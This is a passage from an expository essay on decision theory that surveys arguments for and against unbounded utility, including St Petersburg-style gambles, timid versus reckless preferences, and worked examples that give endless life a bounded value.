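| The aquarium is infinitely better than the park | violated | satisfied |
| n days are worth n, and endless life is infinitely better | violated | violated |
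| n days are worth 2 − 2^(1−n), and endless life is worth 2 | satisfied | satisfied |

Russell and Isaacs prove that complete and transitive preferences satisfy an infinite version of the independence axiom exactly when they satisfy Limitedness and the ordinary independence axiom. One can then represent each outcome by a possibly infinite list of bounded numbers. The agent compares expected values at the first position and uses later positions only to break ties. For Maggie, the first position records the aquarium and the second records the park.

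This structure can put Pascal's salvation in first place, provided that earthly goods are bounded. It also allows several levels of infinite value, so one heaven can be infinitely better than life on earth and another infinitely better than that heaven. But there must be a highest level. If every heaven had an infinitely better one above it, someone could again construct a gamble that was better than all its possible results. The levels can still descend without end, so an agent could consistently consider today's happiness infinitely more important than tomorrow's, tomorrow's infinitely more important than the next day's, and so on. Russell and Isaacs find this asymmetry surprising and offer no intuitive reason for it beyond the argument that leads to it.

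### Improving every prize

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano (2022) derives a contradiction from fewer assumptions about preferences. He assumes that no gamble is better than itself and that improving every possible result of a gamble improves the gamble, even if there are infinitely many results. He doesn't assume that preferences are complete or transitive, or that numbers can represent them.

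Suppose an endless list of outcomes starts with a baseline, and each later outcome is more than twice as good as the one before. Their utilities might be 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. A gamble gives the baseline with probability 1/2, the outcome worth 1 with probability 1/4, the outcome worth 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.

We can now replace each result with a coin toss between the baseline and the next outcome on the list. Instead of the baseline, the agent gets an even chance of 0 or 1; instead of 1, an even chance of 0 or 3, worth 1.5; and instead of 3, an even chance of 0 or 9, worth 4.5. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble should be better.

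But the probabilities haven't changed. The baseline has probability 1/2, the outcome worth 1 has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the outcome worth 3 has probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on. The agent has improved every result and ended up with the original gamble, which must therefore be better than itself.

If the list of outcomes ends, one replacement has to be a loss. Suppose the best outcome is worth 9 and the gamble gives it with probability 1/16, with the remaining 1/16 going to the baseline. To restore the original probabilities, the agent has to replace the 9 with 0, because there is no better outcome to toss a coin for. The earlier replacements add 1/4 + 1/8 + 3/16 = 9/16 to the expected utility, and this last one subtracts 9/16. As with the two-ticket lottery, a loss at the top cancels the gains wherever the list is cut off. The infinite version has no best outcome, so this loss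 never occurs.

The problem becomes worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Consider payoffs of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. They contribute 1/2, −3/4, 9/8, −27/16 and so on to the expected utility. If we add these contributions in pairs, starting with the first two, every pair has a negative sum, so the gamble should be worse than receiving nothing. If we instead leave the first contribution by itself and pair the rest in order, the first contribution and every pair's sum are positive, so the gamble should be better than receiving nothing.

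If the gamble stops after a fixed number of payoffs, its expected utility is 1/2, −1/4, 7/8 and −13/16 at the first four cut-offs and keeps changing sign after that, so neither accepting nor refusing is preferred in the limit. Someone who relies only on such comparisons can avoid the contradiction but must leave the two options unranked.

Christiano argues that hyperreal utilities don't help, because the contradictions come from preferences between gambles rather than from a shortage of numbers. One reader who favours hyperreals agreed about gambles, but thought hyperreals were still useful for comparing infinitely good universes. Christiano considers rejecting unbounded utility the easiest solution. For people committed to unbounded utility, he suggests the more drastic option of abandoning probabilities as a way to represent uncertainty and finding another way to describe preferences between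 uncertain situations.

A less drastic response is to allow only gambles with finitely many possible results. Christiano doubts that this leaves much of the original idea. For example, if a person could face infinitely many different decisions, their parents' choices about how to raise them could have infinitely many possible outcomes, even if each of those decisions has only finitely many. Another reader proposed allowing infinite gambles whose expected utilities converge, which would require extreme outcomes to be sufficiently improbable. This rules out the St Petersburg game, but an agent who accepts the restriction can't give the game even a small positive probability.

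### Timid and reckless preferences

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that anyone who wants to avoid these problems faces a difficult choice even between simple finite gambles. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9 per cent chance of 10 years. Each further exchange multiplies the years by 10 and reduces the probability by only 0.1 per cent of its current value. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years.

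Beckstead and Thomas call someone "timid" if they refuse an exchange of this kind no matter how many years the devil adds or how little he reduces the probability. They call someone "reckless" if they accept a long enough series of exchanges to give up a certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous one. The only other possibility is to accept each exchange as an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which violates transitivity. An agent who maximises expected utility is reckless exactly when their utility is unbounded, and timid exactly when it is bounded.

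Reckless agents face a version of the St Petersburg problem even if they do not maximise expected utility. For any prize, there is another so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain. There is a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that gives these prizes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is better than each of its possible results, so the agent would exchange any result for another chance to play.

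Recklessness also makes it hard to deny that endless life is infinitely good. Suppose a reckless agent can have 100 years of life for certain, or a one in a trillion chance of living forever. For this agent, a one in a trillion chance of a long enough finite life is better than the certain 100 years. If living forever is better than that finite life, the same chance of living forever is better still. The argument works for every positive probability and every finite life, so an agent who began with only finite values has to treat endless life as Pascal treated salvation.

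Ignoring small probabilities is one way to be timid. Beckstead and Thomas consider an improved version of this rule, under which an agent ignores a gamble's best and worst results when their total probability is below a threshold, except to break ties. This leads to strange decisions near the threshold. For example, the agent would not prefer creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the threshold to creating one with a probability just above it.

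### Defences of unbounded utility

Kennaway answers the argument from Savage's axioms by applying Jaynes's rule. Savage includes infinite gambles from the start, whereas Kennaway starts with acts that have finitely many consequences and adds infinite acts only as limits of finite ones. Every set of preferences that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies Kennaway's, but Kennaway's also allow preferences with unbounded utility.

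Kennaway compares expected utility to the area under a curve. Mathematicians define area for simple curves first, then extend the definition by taking limits. Some curves, such as an endless wave, still have no total area, but nobody concludes from this that the real numbers must have an upper bound. Kennaway likewise sees no reason to conclude that utility must have an upper bound just because some gambles have no expected utility.

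This approach allows some unproblematic gambles that Savage's axioms exclude. For example, a game that pays n units if the first heads comes on toss n is worth 2 units, but Savage's theory excludes it because it requires unbounded utility. Kennaway also includes the St Petersburg game, with infinite utility, and excludes the Pasadena game. But the Petrograd game then has infinite utility too, so the agent is indifferent between it and the St Petersburg game, even though the Petrograd game always pays more.

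One reader objected that some people do give a positive probability to being offered a Pasadena game, and have preferences about it. The reader argued that setting those preferences aside makes the problem easier but doesn't solve it. Kennaway replied that no preferences about such games with unbounded payoffs could satisfy Savage's axioms, and that every theory must leave something out. This is a good answer to someone whose only reason for bounding utility is Fishburn's theorem. It is less effective against Russell and Isaacs, because an agent with Kennaway's preferences would still pay $100 to exchange any known prize for a new St Petersburg ticket.

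Goodsell also defends unbounded utility and tries to keep as many of the standard principles as possible. He points out that many plausible ethical theories imply that utility is unbounded. For example, if every life saved matters as much as every other, saving enough lives can outweigh any fixed good. Goodsell develops axioms for unbounded utility and proves them consistent. He accepts that they have surprising consequences, but thinks any theory of unbounded utility will have some.

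A consistent theory does not have to justify Lin's trip or Christiano's replacements, because it can keep the sure-thing principle for finite lists and reject it for infinite ones. Such a theory faces Russell and Isaacs's challenge to explain why the reasons for the finite principle fail when the list is infinite. The cut-off calculations suggest that they fail because an agent with an infinite list can count a gain in every case and omit the corresponding loss, whereas in a finite problem the largest prize limits the gains the agent can count. This explains how the preferences conflict, but it does not show that a rational agent should have them.

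### An endless life with a finite value

If endless life is better than every finite life, continuity requires the utility of finite lives to be bounded, because it gives endless life a finite utility and every finite life is worth less. An agent can then treat endless life as a single outcome and use its value in ordinary calculations.

Suppose that death now is worth 0, n days of life are worth 2 − 2^(1−n), and endless life is worth 2. One day is then worth 1, two days 1.5, and three days 1.75, with each extra day adding half as much as the one before. As lives get longer, their values approach 2, the value of endless life, so there is no discontinuity at infinity.

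The agent chooses between three certain days of life and a gamble that gives endless life with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The three days are worth 1.75 and the gamble is worth 2p, so the gamble is better only if p is greater than 0.875. If endless life is instead worth ∞, on the extended real line, the gamble is better for every positive p.

| Certain alternative | Probability of endless life needed with bounded utility | Probability needed if endless life is worth ∞ |
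|---|---|---|
| 1 day | more than 0.5 | any above 0 |
| 2 days | more than 0.75 | any above 0 |
| 3 days | more than 0.875 | any above 0 |
| 10 days | more than about 0.999 | any above 0 |

Replacing endless life with N days leads to nearly the same advice on the bounded scale. If p is 0.88, the gamble is better than three certain days when the prize is endless life or at least 8 days. If p is 0.87, the gamble is worse for endless life and for every N. The two treatments can differ at the threshold, where p is exactly 0.875. There the gamble ties with three certain days if the prize is endless life, but is worse for every N.

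If the agent instead values each day at 1 unit, then for every fixed positive p it will prefer the gamble on N days once N is large enough, as with the other tiny chances of enormous prizes. Only the bound on utility sets a minimum probability below which the agent rejects the gamble however large N is.

Bounded utilities can still be discontinuous at infinity. Suppose we valued endless life at 3 and left the other values unchanged. All the utilities would still be bounded, but the values of finite lives would tend to 2, which is 1 unit less than the value of endless life. The gamble would then be better than three certain days if p were greater than about 0.583. Setting the value of endless life at 2 requires the further assumption that it is worth no more than the limit of the values of finite lives.

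### What the bound costs

The bound also changes choices between finite outcomes. On the scale just used, an agent prefers three certain days to a 50 per cent chance of a thousand days, because the first option is worth 1.75 and the second slightly less than 1. It also prefers a 50 per cent chance of 13 days to a 49.99 per cent chance of living forever.

A less extreme scale only delays such choices. Suppose the value still to be gained from living longer halves every 10,000 days, or about 27 years, instead of every day. The agent then prefers any chance of endless life above about 1 in 4,800 to three certain days. But it would still reject a 99.9 per cent chance of endless life for a certain 100,000 days, about 274 years. Someone has to choose how quickly the value of additional life falls, much as the designer of an agent has to choose a discount factor.

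Yudkowsky objects that a theory should not determine this choice. In a comment that Christiano quotes below his own post, Yudkowsky says that the utility function "is not up for grabs" and that he loves life "without limit or upper bound". The objection is strongest when the bound has no other justification. Someone who cares less and less about additional years already has bounded preferences and would not have to change them to satisfy the theory.

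Beckstead and Thomas use two coin tosses to show how severe the resulting risk aversion can be. The first gives 10 billion years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If the utility of 10 billion happy years is close enough to the upper bound, the extra years add less utility than the extra second of misery subtracts, so the agent should choose the first toss.

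A bound on the value of the whole world would also make the importance of helping people depend on distant events. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world might already be close to its maximum value. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible because nobody involved can affect the distant galaxies or be affected by them.

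A bound also doesn't prevent agents from betting on very unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that life has always been good, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Its citizens can either give everyone alive a modest benefit if the history is true, or give a few people a similar benefit if the conspiracy is real. If the history is true, the world is already so near its maximum value that benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. An agent with bounded utility may therefore prefer to help a few people in the very unlikely case that the history is false.

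Russell and Isaacs defend the principles that exclude such unbounded preferences, but they are unsure whether to accept the consequences. They discuss McGee's later complaint that an agent with bounded utility must prefer a chocolate bar today to a thousand years of happiness, if those years start far enough in the future. They also discuss an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, in which Methuselah would give up a certain dollar for any positive chance of extra years of life, however small, if the number of years were large enough. His preferences seem reasonable to Russell and Isaacs. But unless he considers some finite lifespan infinitely better than a dollar, someone could use those preferences to construct a St Petersburg gamble over years of life. Methuselah would then give up any finite lifespan for a ticket to the gamble, even though the ticket could only give him another finite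 lifespan.
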